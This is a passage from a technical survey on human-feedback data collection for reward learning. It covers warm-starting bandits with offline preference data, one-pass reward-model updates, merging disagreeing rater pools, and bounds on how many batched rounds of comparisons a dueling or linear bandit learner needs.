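Agnihotri, Ramachandran and colleagues (2024), in *Online Bandit Learning with Offline Preference Data for Improved RLHF*, start from the possibility that the old raters were careless or badly informed. In their model there are K fixed responses and no prompts, and the reward is linear with unknown weights θ. Two numbers describe the rater. Deliberateness, ω, sets how consistently the rater chooses the response that seems better to them:

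P(a beats b) = σ(ω · (r_rater(a) − r_rater(b))).

When two responses differ in reward by 0.3, the rater chooses the better one 50% of the time at ω = 0, 57% at ω = 1 and 95% at ω = 10. Each of the rater's weights differs from the true one by a random error of standard deviation 1/τ, where τ is the rater's knowledgeability. τ can also describe how far a new user's tastes differ from those of the people who supplied the old answers. The paper writes β for ω and λ for τ.

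The algorithm, warmPref-PS, uses posterior sampling:

1. Start with a Gaussian belief about θ and update it on the old comparisons, using the model of the rater. The result is the informed prior.
2. Draw one θ at random from the current belief and give the response that is best under it.
3. Observe a numerical reward, update the belief, and return to step 2.

Exploration comes from the random draw. If the informed prior gives response 1's reward a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.07, and response 2's a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, the first draw favours response 2 about 31% of the time. That chance rises or falls as rewards for response 2 come in.

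Knowledgeability limits how much the old data can be worth. Near an even split, n comparisons estimate a reward difference with a variance of about 4/n. The rater's own error adds 1/τ², which more comparisons from the same rater do not reduce. At τ = 10, the 900 old comparisons of response 1 are worth about 277 comparisons from the people whose preferences matter now, and a million would be worth just under 400. Pooling counts each old comparison as equal to a new one, however many there are.

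To bound regret, Agnihotri and colleagues use the old data to narrow the options. If a set U of responses, chosen from the old data, contains the best one with probability at least 1 − ε, the regret over N steps is at most about

√(N · |U| · log |U|) + C · N · ε,

where |U| is the expected size of the set and C is the range of expected rewards. With 100 responses, N = 10,000 and no old data, the bound is about 2,150. If the old data narrow the choice to 10 responses, it falls to about 490 with ε = 0.1% and C = 1. With ε = 5%, it is about 980, because excluding the best response is expensive.

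However, the set in the proof contains every response that has won at least one old comparison or never appeared in one. With noisy raters, nearly every response wins eventually, so more old data can make the set larger. In the same example, the paper's bound on the size of U falls below 100 only if ω is above about 140, and a rater with ω = 140 would spot a reward difference of 0.05 in 99.9% of cases. The algorithm doesn't depend on this set and could do much better than the bound. Agnihotri and colleagues report that a practical approximation substantially outperformed the baselines in their experiments.

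The estimate of how much old data suffices is too optimistic when deliberateness is low. For two responses with a reward difference of 0.3, ω = 1 and no initial preference between them, the formula predicts that about ten comparisons are enough to identify the better one with 95% probability. But a majority of ten such comparisons is right only about 68% of the time.

The new feedback in warmPref-PS is a numerical score, such as a reward model or a single user might give, rather than a comparison. The regret analysis therefore doesn't apply directly to rounds of human comparisons, although the informed prior could be updated on them in the same way. *Multi-Objective Reward and Preference Optimization* (Agnihotri, 2025) extends the approach to learning from comparisons of whole sequences of actions. Its algorithm, PSPL, also models the competence of the offline raters.

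### Updating without refitting on everything

To avoid the growing cost of refitting on the whole pool, Li, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Provably Efficient RLHF Pipeline*, use each comparison once and then discard it. For a comparison with feature difference z, and y equal to 1 if the first response won and 0 otherwise, the update is

θ_new = θ − s · H⁻¹ · (σ(z · θ) − y) · z,

followed by a projection that keeps θ within its permitted range. Here s is a step size. H is a covariance matrix like Σ_off, except that each comparison counts in proportion to how informative it is under the current estimate. A lopsided pair, whose result was nearly certain in advance, therefore adds little to H.

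Refitting after each of N comparisons takes time of order N² log N and requires storing all of them. The one-pass update takes time of order N and uses a fixed amount of storage. Weighting by actual information also improves the error bound by a factor of 1/√κ, which is about 2 when κ = 0.2 and 12 when κ = 0.007.

A developer can run the old dataset through this update once and keep only θ and H, which act as an informed prior centred on θ, with H as its confidence. Multiplying H by 0.1 before the first new round would make ten old comparisons count as much as one new comparison. This method requires the features to stay fixed. If the developer retrains the whole reward model between rounds, H describes features that no longer exist, and the old comparisons are needed again. Storing them costs little, so they are worth keeping.

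Li and colleagues tested the update on a reward model that takes its 4,096 features from Llama-3-8B-Instruct. The methods selected 6,400 comparisons from UltraFeedback, a public preference dataset. The results are averages over five runs.

| Choice of comparisons | Fitting method | Accuracy | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | Refit on all selected so far | 69.51% | 4,876 s |
| Most uncertain | Refit on all selected so far | 69.82% | 4,982 s |
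| Random | One pass | 68.97% | 1,456 s |
| Most uncertain | One pass | 70.43% | 1,489 s |

The one-pass update was more than three times as fast as refitting. The differences in accuracy are small compared with the spread between runs (0.3 to 0.6 points), and with random selection the one-pass update was slightly less accurate. It is best seen as a way to save computation with little or no loss in accuracy.

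### When the two sources disagree

Suppose 900 old comparisons put response 1 ahead of the baseline by 0.5. The developer then collects 100 new comparisons from raters who follow different instructions, and under their standards the difference is only 0.1. The table shows the average estimate under several ways of merging the data, and the standard error each would have if the old and new raters had agreed.

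| Method | Average estimate if the raters differ (truth 0.1) | Standard error if they agree |
|---|---|---|
| New comparisons only | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| Pool everything | 0.46 | 0.06 |
| Draw 100 old pairs with replacement | 0.30 | 0.15 |
| Weight each old pair by 1/9 | 0.30 | 0.11 |
| Prior that allows a rater difference of 0.3 | 0.22 | 0.14 |

Pooling is the most precise method if the raters agree, but the most misleading if they don't. The uncertainty width can't be used to detect disagreement because it doesn't depend on the raters' answers. After pooling, the width is 0.03, and even with β = 4 the margin of error is only 0.13, while the actual error is 0.36. Weighting the old pairs gives the same estimate as sampling them, with less noise, so sampling is mainly useful when the old dataset is too large to process in full.

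A developer can measure how much the new raters disagree with the old ones by giving the new raters some of the old pairs. If the win rates on 500 re-judged pairs match the earlier ones within sampling error, the developer has little reason to discount the old answers for rater disagreement. Pairs that several old raters judged are better for this test, because two careful people often disagree about a close pair.

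Pooling old and new comparisons with different prompts causes problems when the reward model is too simple to fit both sets. For example, a model might have a single feature, response length, whose true weight is +0.3 on technical questions and −0.1 in casual conversation. If 90% of the pooled comparisons are technical, the fitted weight is about +0.26, and the policy learns to write overly long replies in conversation. A richer model could learn both weights, but the old prompts would still dominate its training. This is a realistic concern with data like Llama 2's open-source comparisons, which come largely from StackExchange. Sampling old pairs to match the mix of new prompts reduces the problem.

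Stale responses are more of a problem for methods that train the policy directly than for reward models. Xiong and colleagues report that Liu and co-workers found offline data typically make DPO less effective, especially when their distribution differs from the target policy's. HPO is vulnerable to this problem because its loss is a form of DPO, but its simulation did not test for it because the old pairs came from the reference policy. Reward models benefit more from old responses, which still provide examples of bad answers. Meta's decision to use only the latest batches for DPO in Llama 3 is consistent with this difference.

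The most direct way to choose a weight for the old comparisons is to test several weights on a held-out sample of new ones. A developer can fit the reward model with the old data at full weight, at a tenth and at zero, and keep the model that best predicts the held-out answers. With 2,000 held-out comparisons and accuracy near 70%, the standard error is about one percentage point, so only a fairly large difference would be clear after one round. The test becomes more precise as later rounds add held-out comparisons.

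## How many rounds are enough with a fixed set of options

The theory of how many rounds a schedule needs is clearest for the dueling bandit, which has K fixed options, no prompts and no old data. The gap of option j, Δ_j, is the chance that the best option beats it, minus one half. As before, the regret of a comparison is the average gap of its two options.

### Elimination in rounds

Agarwal, Ghuge and Nagarajan (2022), in *Batched Dueling Bandits*, introduced the version of this problem with a limited number of rounds. Their simplest algorithm compares the surviving options equally often, drops the clear losers and makes the next round larger:

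1. Set the growth factor q = N^(1/B) and start with all K options.
2. In round k, compare every pair of surviving options q^k times, rounded down.
3. Drop any option that lost clearly to another one, meaning that the other's win rate in this round was above 1/2 + √(log(6NK²B) / (2q^k)).
4. Repeat until the N comparisons run out. A sole survivor is compared with itself.

The margin in step 3 is wide enough that, with probability at least 1 − 1/N, every observed win rate in every round is within the margin of the true win rate. When this holds, the best option survives every round.

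In the first example, C is the best of the three responses, and the gaps are 0.146 for A and 0.074 for B. With N = 10^6 and six rounds, q is 10. The first two rounds, with 10 and 100 comparisons per pair, cannot drop anything because their margins, 0.99 and 0.31, are larger than both gaps. In the third round, 1,000 comparisons per pair reduce the margin to 0.10, and A drops out. In the fourth, 10,000 comparisons of B with C reduce it to 0.03, and B drops out.

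The table gives typical runs for four schedules, with the bound on regret that Agarwal and colleagues prove.

| Rounds, B | N^(1/B) | Comparisons until only C is left | Regret | Proven bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1,000 | 1,000,000 | 37,300 | 3,400,000 |
| 3 | 100 | 30,300 | 2,200 | 345,000 |
| 6 | 10 | 13,330 | 620 | 36,000 |
| 14 | 2.7 | 7,449 | 450 | 10,000 |

With two rounds, the first has 1,000 comparisons per pair. This is usually just too few to drop B, in which case the second round compares B with C 997,000 times. The proven bounds are far above the typical regrets. For two and three rounds they are uninformative, because they exceed the regret of 146,000 from comparing A with itself a million times.

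### Why the factor is N^(1/B)

The bound in the last column is

3K · N^(1/B) · log(6NK²B) · Σ 1/Δ_j,

where the sum runs over the options that are worse than the best one. An option survives a round only if its gap is at most twice the margin. This means that each pair had at most 2 log(6NK²B) / Δ_j² comparisons in that round. A learner that checked after every answer could drop the option at about that point. A learner that works in rounds may just miss it and then has to complete another round, q times as large. This overshoot is the factor N^(1/B). The factor K appears because an option meets every other survivor, and multiplying the number of comparisons by the gap Δ_j turns 1/Δ_j² into 1/Δ_j.

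If B equals log N, the factor is e, or about 2.7, for any budget. The natural logarithm of a million is 13.8, which corresponds to the fourteen-round row. Rounds beyond that can reduce the bound only by a constant factor.

Agarwal and colleagues prove that for any algorithm with B rounds there is a problem on which its regret is at least of order K · N^(1/B) / (B² · Δ_min), where Δ_min is the smallest gap. The number of rounds must therefore be at least of order log N / log log N to keep the regret within logarithmic factors of a fully online learner's. For a million comparisons, this is about five rounds, ignoring constant factors.

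### Condorcet winners and transitivity

The bound for all-pairs elimination assumes a Condorcet winner, an option that beats each of the others more than half the time. The other options may still form a cycle. Without a Condorcet winner, the algorithm can eliminate every option. For example, if A clearly beats B, B clearly beats C, and C clearly beats A, the algorithm drops all three because each clearly loses to another.

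Comparing all pairs is expensive, since 100 options make 4,950 pairs. Agarwal and colleagues reduce this cost under two stronger conditions. Both assume that the options have an order such that, whenever i ranks above j and j above k, the gaps between them satisfy a rule:

- Strong stochastic transitivity: the gap between i and k is at least as large as the gap between i and j and the gap between j and k.
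- Stochastic triangle inequality: the gap between i and k is at most the sum of those two.

The Bradley-Terry model satisfies both, because the logistic curve keeps rising past one half but flattens as it rises. In the example, the gap between C and A is 0.146, larger than either of the other two gaps (0.074 each) and just below their sum of 0.149.

Under these conditions, the learner can pick a random seed set of about √K options and compare the survivors only with the seeds. If some option clearly beats every seed, the learner keeps only the options that beat them all and compares those in pairs. This group is small because, on average, at most √K options are better than the best seed. Another version splits each round into two, first comparing the seeds with one another and then comparing every survivor with one undefeated seed, so it takes twice as many rounds.

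| Method | Conditions | Rounds | Regret, without constants |
|---|---|---|---|
| All pairs | Condorcet winner | B | K² · N^(1/B) · log N / Δ_min |
| Seed set | Both transitivity conditions | B + 1 | √K · N^(1/B) · log N · Σ 1/Δ_j |
| One undefeated seed | Both transitivity conditions | 2B + 1 | K · B · N^(1/B) · log N / Δ_min |
| Lower bound for any algorithm | Holds even with both conditions | B | K · N^(1/B) / (B² · Δ_min) |

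A recursive version of the seed method replaces √K with K^0.17 but uses B + 10 rounds instead of B + 1. For 100 options, this reduces the factor from 10 to about 2.

### Nearly matching the best sequential regret

With only a Condorcet winner, all-pairs elimination has a regret that grows like K² log N, while the best fully online algorithms achieve K log N plus a term that does not depend on N. Agarwal, Ghuge and Nagarajan (2022), in *An Asymptotically Optimal Batched Algorithm for the Dueling Bandit Problem*, nearly close this difference with an algorithm called C2B. Unlike all-pairs elimination, which judges options only on the latest round, C2B pools the answers from all rounds. In each round:

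1. For every surviving option, list the options that it has beaten by a clear margin so far.
2. Make the option with the longest list the candidate.
3. Compare each option on the candidate's list only with the candidate.
4. Compare each remaining option with all survivors.
5. Drop any option that has lost to another by a margin that allows for all N comparisons.

Step 4 protects against a false candidate. Suppose five options are numbered from best to worst. Option 2 has clearly beaten 3, 4 and 5, while option 1 has so far clearly beaten only option 2, so option 2 is the candidate. If option 1 were compared only with the candidate, it could never beat more options than option 2 has, and option 2 would stay the candidate. Once the true winner is the candidate and has beaten all the others, each of them is compared only with the winner, and the number of pairs per round falls from order K²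 to order K.

With log N rounds, the regret is of the order of

K² · log K · log(log K / Δ_min) / Δ_min² + Σ log(KN) / Δ_j.

Only the second term grows with N, and it has the same form as the best sequential results. The first term can dominate at realistic budgets. For 100 options and a smallest gap of 0.01, it is about 2.8 billion before constants, whereas the total regret over a million comparisons cannot exceed 500,000. The theorem is therefore of little use for a budget of that size.

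The experiments are more encouraging. Agarwal and colleagues used preference data from search engines, sushi tastings and Irish elections, with 6 to 30 options and budgets of 100,000 or 1 million comparisons. With log N rounds, rounded down, C2B did about as well as RUCB, a standard fully online algorithm, on every dataset except one drawn from Yahoo's search data. With six more rounds, it always beat RUCB. It also matched RMED, a stronger online algorithm, except on the Yahoo data. For the elections and two of the search datasets, the researchers chose subsets of the options so that a Condorcet winner would exist, so these results don't show what happens without one.

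### A guarantee that holds whatever the gaps

A regret bound of log N / Δ is excellent when the gap Δ is large but useless when it is tiny. Bounding the regret for the worst possible gap instead takes far fewer rounds. These results are for the ordinary bandit, which has numerical rewards instead of comparisons. Perchet, Rigollet and colleagues (2016) worked out such guarantees for two options in *Batched Bandit Problems*, with clinical trials in mind.

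Let t₁, t₂, …, t_B = N be the numbers of trials completed by the end of each round. After t trials, the learner can detect a gap of about 1/√t. The worst gap for round k + 1 is one that was slightly too small to detect at t_k. It costs about 1/√t_k per trial, so the round has a regret of about t_(k+1) / √t_k. In the first round nothing is known and the gap may be close to 1, so the regret is about t₁. No round should be worse than the others, which gives

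t₁ = a and t_(k+1) = a · √t_k.

If t_k is a raised to the power s_k, then s₁ = 1 and s_(k+1) = 1 + s_k / 2, so s_k = 2 − 2^(1−k). The last round has to end at N. Therefore

a = N^(1 / (2 − 2^(1−B))),

and the worst-case regret is of order a. For N = 10^6 and B = 3, the exponent is 4/7, and the rounds end near 2,683, 138,950 and 1,000,000. Perchet and colleagues also adjust the grid for logarithmic factors, which moves the first two ends to about 3,900 and 95,500.

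With unlimited rounds, the worst-case regret is of order √N, or 1,000 for a million trials. With B rounds, the exponent of N exceeds one half by 1 / (2(2^B − 1)), so each additional round roughly halves the excess. When 2^B reaches log N, the excess contributes a constant factor of about 1.6. The number of rounds needed is therefore of order log log N, or about four for a million trials. Squaring the budget to 10^12 trials adds one more round.

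The geometric grid, whose ends grow by a constant factor of N^(1/B), is designed instead to keep the regret close to log N / Δ for every gap Δ, including large ones. For a gap of 1/√t_k, the best possible regret is about √t_k, and the actual regret is larger by a factor of t_(k+1) / t_k. Making this factor the same for every k gives geometric growth. The table shows how much each grid loses in the worst case for N = 10^6, ignoring logarithms.

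| Rounds | Worst-case regret ÷ √N, geometric grid | Worst-case regret ÷ √N, growing grid | Ends of the growing grid before the last |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 32 | 10 | 10,000 |
| 3 | 10 | 2.7 | 2,683; 138,950 |
| 4 | 5.6 | 1.6 | 1,585; 63,100; 398,100 |
| 5 | 4.0 | 1.2 | 1,250; 44,200; 262,600; 640,400 |

Suppose that two options differ by 0.01, that each trial has noise of standard deviation 1, and that the learner commits to the leader before the last of three rounds. With the geometric grid, the learner commits after 10,000 trials, picks the wrong option 31% of the time and has an expected regret of about 3,100. With the growing grid, it commits after 138,950 trials, picks the wrong option 3% of the time and has an expected regret of about 960. The geometric grid is better when the gap is large enough to show within 100 trials, because the learner can then drop the worse option after those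 100 trials. With the growing grid, the worse option gets about 1,340 trials before the learner can drop it.

Rounds of equal size do badly on both counts. Splitting a million trials into three equal rounds puts about 167,000 into the worse option before the learner sees any result, however obvious the difference is. In simulations with five rounds and a gap of 0.1, Perchet and colleagues found that the growing grid had lower regret than the geometric and equal-sized grids. For Gaussian rewards and 10,000 to 40,000 trials, it also beat UCB2, an algorithm that needed about 50 rounds, although UCB2 did better in most other cases. They point out that in a study that measures patients after six months, three rounds take a year and a half, while the 56 rounds that UCB2 might use take 28 years.

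*Batched Multi-armed Bandits Problem* (Gao, Han and colleagues, 2019) extends these results to K options. Its algorithm tries all the surviving options equally often, drops those whose average is clearly too low, and spends the last round on the leader. Its worst-case regret is of order √K · N^(1/(2 − 2^(1−B))), up to logarithmic factors, and no algorithm with B rounds can do substantially better. That remains true if the learner sets the size of each round after seeing earlier results, apart from a possible factor of 1/B² that the paper leaves open. Fixing the round sizes in advance therefore adds very little to the worst-case regret.

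Adaptive batch sizes are useful when the gaps are large. Esfandiari, Karbasi and colleagues (2020), in *Regret Bounds for Batched Bandits*, use them to replace K / Δ_min in the regret bound with Σ 1/Δ_j, which can be smaller by up to a factor of K. The analysis of all-pairs elimination for comparisons follows theirs. Kalkanlı and Özgür (2021), in *Batched Thompson Sampling*, avoid the choice between grids. Their learner chooses options by sampling from its current posterior distribution and does not need N in advance. It achieves both kinds of guarantee, up to logarithmic factors, in at most order log N rounds.

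### Whether log log N rounds suffice for comparisons

The published proofs of the log log N round count appear to cover only numerical rewards. Agarwal and colleagues' theorems for comparisons all contain N^(1/B) and depend on the gaps.

The argument seems to carry over, though with a worse dependence on K. This sketch assumes that there is a Condorcet winner and that the learner runs all-pairs elimination on the growing grid. There are fewer than K²/2 pairs, so a round of n comparisons gives each pair at least 2n/K². With high probability, every option that survives the round then has a gap of at most about K · √(log N / n). If this round ends at t and the next ends at a · √t, the next round's regret is at most of order K · a · √(log N). Summing over the rounds adds a factor of B. The total is of order √N when B is about log log N, with a factor of K where Gao and colleagues have √K. This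 is not a published theorem, and it leaves open whether the extra √K is necessary.

Recent work has improved the standard to which schedules in rounds are compared. Wang and Ding (2026), in *Tree-Guided Identify-Then-Exploit*, find the Condorcet winner, for a fixed gap, with a number of comparisons proportional to K instead of K². They run knockout tournaments on blocks of 1, 2, 4, 8 and more options, and the winner of each block plays the current champion. Only the matches that involve the true winner have to come out right, so cycles among the others do no harm, but no two options may be exactly tied. Their regret then grows like K log N without any transitivity condition. (It counts 1 for every comparison except that of the winner with itself.)

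The algorithm is fully online because each match continues until its result is clear. Matches at the same level of a tournament could run in parallel in one round, but some would need far more comparisons than others, so a fixed round size would bring back the overshoot.

Other recent papers address related problems. *Practical and Optimal Algorithm for Linear Contextual Bandits with Rare Parameter Updates* (2026) cites several algorithms that need only order log log N updates when rewards depend on features, again with numerical rewards. *Selecting the Best Few with Human Evaluators* (2026) combines ratings and comparisons, but it takes the number of rounds as given, so it helps with choosing the evaluations in a round and not with deciding how many rounds to run. Finding the best possible round is intractable, so its method adds one evaluation at a time, beginning with the one that most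 reduces an approximate loss per unit of cost.

### What a planner can use

The most useful result is that rounds should grow over time. Early rounds should be small because the learner has no answers yet and is mostly asking about options it will soon drop. Later rounds should be larger because the remaining options are close and take many comparisons to separate. Meta's batches for Llama 2 also grew, though for staffing reasons.

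In a bandit, most trials belong to the last round, in which the learner exploits what it knows. Perchet and colleagues call exploration at that point pointless, since no later round can use the information. A developer who pays raters in order to learn therefore has no reason to pay for that round. Without it, the growing grid with three rounds and a million comparisons would stop at 138,950. For this developer, the relevant column of the first table is the number of comparisons until only C is left. Going from three rounds to six reduces that number by 17,000, and going from six to fourteen reduces it by another 6,000.

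These round counts also assume that preferences stay the same. Esfandiari and colleagues show that if rewards can change arbitrarily over time, any algorithm that runs N trials in B rounds can have regret of order N/B. For a million trials split into four rounds, that is about 250,000, compared with about 1,600 when rewards are fixed. If raters change their standards or the workforce turns over between rounds, the regret of a real schedule would fall somewhere between the two.

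These results are hard to apply to language models mainly because there are so many options. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, a single prompt has 10^500 possible responses of 100 tokens. Even 1,000 candidate responses make 499,500 pairs, so comparing each pair once would use about half of a million-comparison budget. The bounds apply directly to a short list of options, such as ten trained policies from which the developer wants to release one. Ten policies make only 45 pairs, and a few rounds of elimination, each with more comparisons than the last, are a sensible way to choose. For training on text, the learner has to generalise from the responses it has compared to those it has not, and the number of features replaces K.

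## How many rounds are enough for a language-model policy

Theorem 3 of Xiong and colleagues is the most direct result for comparisons when the number of features, d, replaces the number of options. It covers online GSHF with the most uncertain opponent (Option II above) and needs no offline dataset.

### Rounds of order d log d

The developer picks a target gap ε and sets

m = d / (κ²ε²), and B to the point from which B ≥ d log B.

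With probability at least 1 − 3δ, at least one of the B main agents then has a suboptimality gap of order at most ε. The total number of comparisons is of order d² / (κ²ε²), ignoring logarithmic factors.

Suppose there are d = 10 features, with L = 1 and ε = 0.1. Ignoring the theorem's unspecified constants, the schedule has 36 rounds of about 25,900 comparisons each, or about 931,000 in all. Halving ε to 0.05 quadruples each round to about 103,500 comparisons but doesn't change the number of rounds, which depends on the number of features. More lopsided pairs also increase only the round size. With L = 5 and ε = 0.1, each round would need about 23 million comparisons.

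As printed, the rule for B uses the smallest positive whole number n with n ≥ d log n, which is always 1 because log 1 is zero. The proof needs the value of n from which the condition always holds. For d = 10, that value is 36, since the condition fails from 2 to 35.

The proof also shows why the two quantities separate. Recall that GSHF scales each round in the covariance matrix to count as one average comparison. If the pairs in a round have a typical width w, the logarithm of the matrix's determinant rises by at least about log(1 + w²). Over B rounds it can rise by at most about d log(1 + B/(dλ)), so in at least one round

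w² ≤ exp( (d/B) · log(1 + B/(dλ)) ) − 1.

With enough rounds, w becomes a modest constant. The gap in that round is at most β × w, and in this scaling β is about √(d / (κ²m)), so β shrinks only when the rounds get larger.

The separation is not quite complete, because the theorem sets λ in proportion to 1/m. For 36 rounds at ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, the formula gives w ≤ 1.4. At ε = 0.01, the rounds are 100 times larger, λ is 100 times smaller, and the limit on w rises to 3.1. Lowering the limit back to 1.4 takes about 84 rounds. The number of rounds needed therefore grows slowly, with log(1/ε). With only d rounds, the bound on the gap stops shrinking, however large the rounds are.

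### One good round, and how to find it

Theorem 3 guarantees that some round produces a good policy, but not that the last round does. A late round is the most likely candidate because the width of any fixed direction never increases as comparisons accumulate. However, the main agent and the permitted opponents change from round to round, so GSHF returns the main agent that performs best on a validation set.

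That choice requires more labels. A policy whose responses are better by 0.1 in reward wins about 52.5% of comparisons. Measuring that lead at three standard errors takes about 3,600 comparisons per policy, or 130,000 for 36 policies, which adds 14% to the budget in the example. Testing only the last few policies would take far fewer comparisons. The developer can compute the KL part of the objective from the two models' probabilities, without raters.

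A target of 0.1 is also loose. In the three-response example, the reference policy has a gap of 0.235 at η = 0.1, so reaching 0.1 would be progress. At η = 0.5 its gap is 0.046, so it already meets the target without any training.

The rule requires far more rounds than laboratories run. Six rounds, the number Meta used for Llama 3, satisfy it for three features but not for four. For the 4,096 features that Li and colleagues took from a Llama model, it gives about 44,000 rounds. Xiong and colleagues point out that the count depends on the complexity of the reward model, not the language model, and that small models already judge simple qualities such as sentiment or politeness well. A reward that varies along only a few directions would need far fewer rounds, but nobody knows how many before collecting data.

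The benchmark is fully online learning, with one comparison per round. Xiong and colleagues prove that its regret is at most of order d√N / κ, up to logarithmic factors. The average gap therefore falls to ε after about d² / (κ²ε²) comparisons, or 259,000 in the example. This is the same order as the 931,000 needed with 36 rounds, and the logarithmic factors missing from both figures could easily account for the difference. In this theory, 36 rounds do about as well as 259,000 updates. The online result also bounds how far the opponent's responses fall short, which matters if customers see them.

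### Updating when the data have changed enough

A learner that can change its policy at any time may still do so rarely. The usual method comes from linear bandits, where rewards are numerical and linear in the features. The learner keeps its policy until the determinant of the covariance matrix has doubled since the last update. The determinant is the product of the eigenvalues, so it grows a lot when a comparison measures a poorly covered direction and very little otherwise.

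In the two-direction example, the matrix has 901 and 1 on its diagonal and a determinant of 901. One comparison of response 2 with the baseline raises the 1 to 2 and doubles the determinant. It would take 901 more comparisons of response 1 with the baseline to double it.

The method works for two reasons. First, the determinant can double only so often. It starts at λ^d and, if every direction has length at most 1, cannot exceed (λ + N/d)^d, so the number of updates is at most

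d · log₂(1 + N / (dλ)).

For d = 10, λ = 1 and a million comparisons, the determinant can double at most 166 times. Waiting for it to double before updating does little harm, because until then a width computed from the old matrix is at most √2 times the up-to-date one. According to *Almost Optimal Batch-Regret Tradeoff for Batch Linear Contextual Bandits* (2021), order d log N updates is the fewest that can achieve regret of order √N, up to smaller logarithmic factors.

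These updates are harder to run in parallel than updates on a fixed grid. *Linear Bandits with Limited Adaptivity and Learning Distributional Optimal Design* (2020) distinguishes the batch model, in which the learner decides in advance when every round will end, from the rare-switch model, in which a round may end after any answer. That flexibility is hard to use when raters are booked. Every batch schedule is also a rare-switch schedule, so the rare-switch model never needs more updates than the batch model.

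Linear features partly solve this problem, because the determinant depends only on the pairs. The developer can sample pairs from the current policies until the determinant doubles, then send them all out for labelling together. The rounds would be very uneven in size, though. If every pair compared response 2 with the baseline, the rounds would contain 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 and 32 comparisons, and the first would take a whole cycle of labelling and retraining for one answer. Huang and colleagues make a similar objection about recommendation and education systems, where preparing a new policy takes a long time relative to the short interval between updates.

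*Efficient Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2025) applies these lazy updates to preference labels. Because the policy stays fixed between updates, the learner can ask raters many questions in parallel. It chooses the questions greedily, using an experimental design that favours informative pairs. The paper also notes that a bound on cumulative regret does not guarantee the quality of the last policy, which is the one a developer would normally release.

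The determinant has no direct equivalent for nonlinear reward models. *A General Framework for Sequential Decision-Making under Adaptivity Constraints* (Xiong, Wang and Yang, 2023) replaces it with a test of fit. The learner keeps all the models whose loss on past data is within a tolerance of the best, and acts on the most optimistic one. It rebuilds the set only when that model's excess loss, including the new data, reaches five times the tolerance. This takes on the order of dH log N updates for a task with H stages, where d now measures how hard the class of models is to learn. Because the test uses the observed outcomes, the developer cannot work out when a round will end before the answers arrive.

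In a simulated control problem with 2,000 episodes, the method reduced the number of policy changes from 2,000 to an average of 92.8 over ten runs, and the running time from 321.6 seconds to 15.9. Its regret was slightly higher than that of the algorithm that updated its policy every episode.

### The cost of a fixed timetable

Xiong, Wang and Yang also analyse the schedule that is easiest to staff, B rounds of equal size fixed beforehand. For a single-stage task with linear rewards, ignoring logarithmic factors, its regret is at most about

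d√N + dN/B.

The first term is the regret of a learner that updates after every trial. The second is the regret added by updating only between rounds. An optimistic learner may spend a whole round on a promising direction, find that it is poor and move on to the next. With d directions, this can happen about d times, and each time can add as much as N/B to the regret.

| Equal rounds, for d = 10 and N = 1,000,000 | Learning term | Timetable term |
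|---|---|---|
| 36 | 10,000 | 278,000 |
| 316 | 10,000 | 31,600 |
| 1,000 | 10,000 | 10,000 |

The paper gives √(N/d) rounds as sufficient, which is 316 here, but with that many rounds the timetable term is still three times the learning term. The two terms are equal at √N rounds. Both results are for numerical rewards.

This is less of a concern for a developer who uses paid raters. The proof divides rounds into good ones, in which the current model fits the new data reasonably well, and bad ones, and shows that the number of bad rounds grows only with (log N)². The extra regret comes from the bad rounds, in which the developer loses only time and labels. Xiong, Wang and Yang show that if each round's size is chosen after the previous round ends, a number of rounds polynomial in log N is enough for regret of order √N.

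Every fixed grid incurs some loss. *Batched Kernelized Bandits* (2026) presents an argument for this from earlier work by Li and Scarlett, for rewards that vary smoothly over a continuous range of options. The argument compares other grids with a reference grid, such as the growing one for a million trials and three rounds, which ends its rounds at 2,683, 138,950 and 1,000,000. Any other three-round grid must either run its first round past 2,683 with no data to guide it, start its second round by trial 2,683 and run it past 138,950, or start its third round by trial 138,950 and run it to the end. In each case, one round begins with too little information for its length, which leads to loss under some reward function. The paper adds a lower bound that also applies when the learner chooses round sizes as it goes.

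### Prompts from one distribution

The number of rounds needed depends heavily on where the prompts come from. *Linear Bandits with Limited Adaptivity and Learning Distributional Optimal Design* shows that if the contexts (here, prompts) come independently from one distribution, order log log N rounds are enough for the best possible regret over N trials, as with a fixed set of options. If an adversary chooses the contexts, any learner with near-optimal regret needs at least order d log N / log(d log N) policy changes, where d is the number of features. For ten features and a million trials, this is about four rounds against at least 28 policy changes, ignoring constants.

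A learner needs fewer rounds when past prompts resemble future ones, because it can use the past prompts to predict the future ones. If the first round contains prompts from the whole mixture, the learner can choose a policy that spreads its questions over every direction that later prompts will involve, which shrinks the confidence widths in those directions. An adversary, however, can hold back a direction until the learner has committed to a policy for the round. Each newly revealed direction then calls for an update, and the adversary can force this d times at each level of precision, which is roughly where d log N comes from.

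Developers choose their own prompts, so they are closer to the easy case as long as they keep the mix of prompts steady. Meta doesn't, because it starts with simple prompts and moves to harder ones. Including some hard prompts in the first round would show early where the learner is uncertain about them. If a product later attracts a new kind of request, such as legal questions, the developer will probably need another round, however many it has already run.

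*Practical and Optimal Algorithm for Linear Contextual Bandits with Rare Parameter Updates* points out drawbacks of the algorithms behind the log log N result. They ignore the contexts that arrive within a round, achieve the best regret only in one regime, and rely on G-optimal design, which chooses options to minimize the largest width. A G-optimal design needs a list of the possible responses to each prompt, but a language model can only supply a sample of them.

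All of these results use numerical rewards. Under the Bradley-Terry model, a comparison is a noisy measurement of the reward along a feature difference, so the same designs should work with an additional factor that depends on κ, but this would need its own proof.

### Stages and random policies

The lower bounds of Huang and colleagues on deployments, mentioned earlier, also depend on the kind of policy. For a task with H stages and d features:

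- A learner that deploys only deterministic policies needs at least order d × H deployments.
- A learner that can deploy any policy, including random mixtures, needs at least order H / ⌈log_d(mH)⌉.

They also provide algorithms that match the first bound, and match the second up to a logarithmic factor. For random policies, the number of samples per deployment depends on how easily the learner can reach each part of the task, and they conjecture that this dependence is unavoidable.

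A deterministic policy always takes the same action in a given situation, so each deployment may explore only a fixed number of new directions out of about d × H. A random mixture of policies can explore many directions at once, but it still has to learn how to reach the later stages. With d = 10 features, H = 20 stages and 100,000 samples per deployment, the bound is about 200 deployments for deterministic policies and about three for mixtures, ignoring constants.

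Ordinary comparisons have H = 1. The second bound is then at most one, so a single round could in principle be enough, while the first bound is still of order d. The second bound applies to language models because they sample their responses. If a developer set the temperature to zero and always compared the same two models, the first bound would apply for any one prompt, though variety across prompts would partly make up for the lack of variety in responses.

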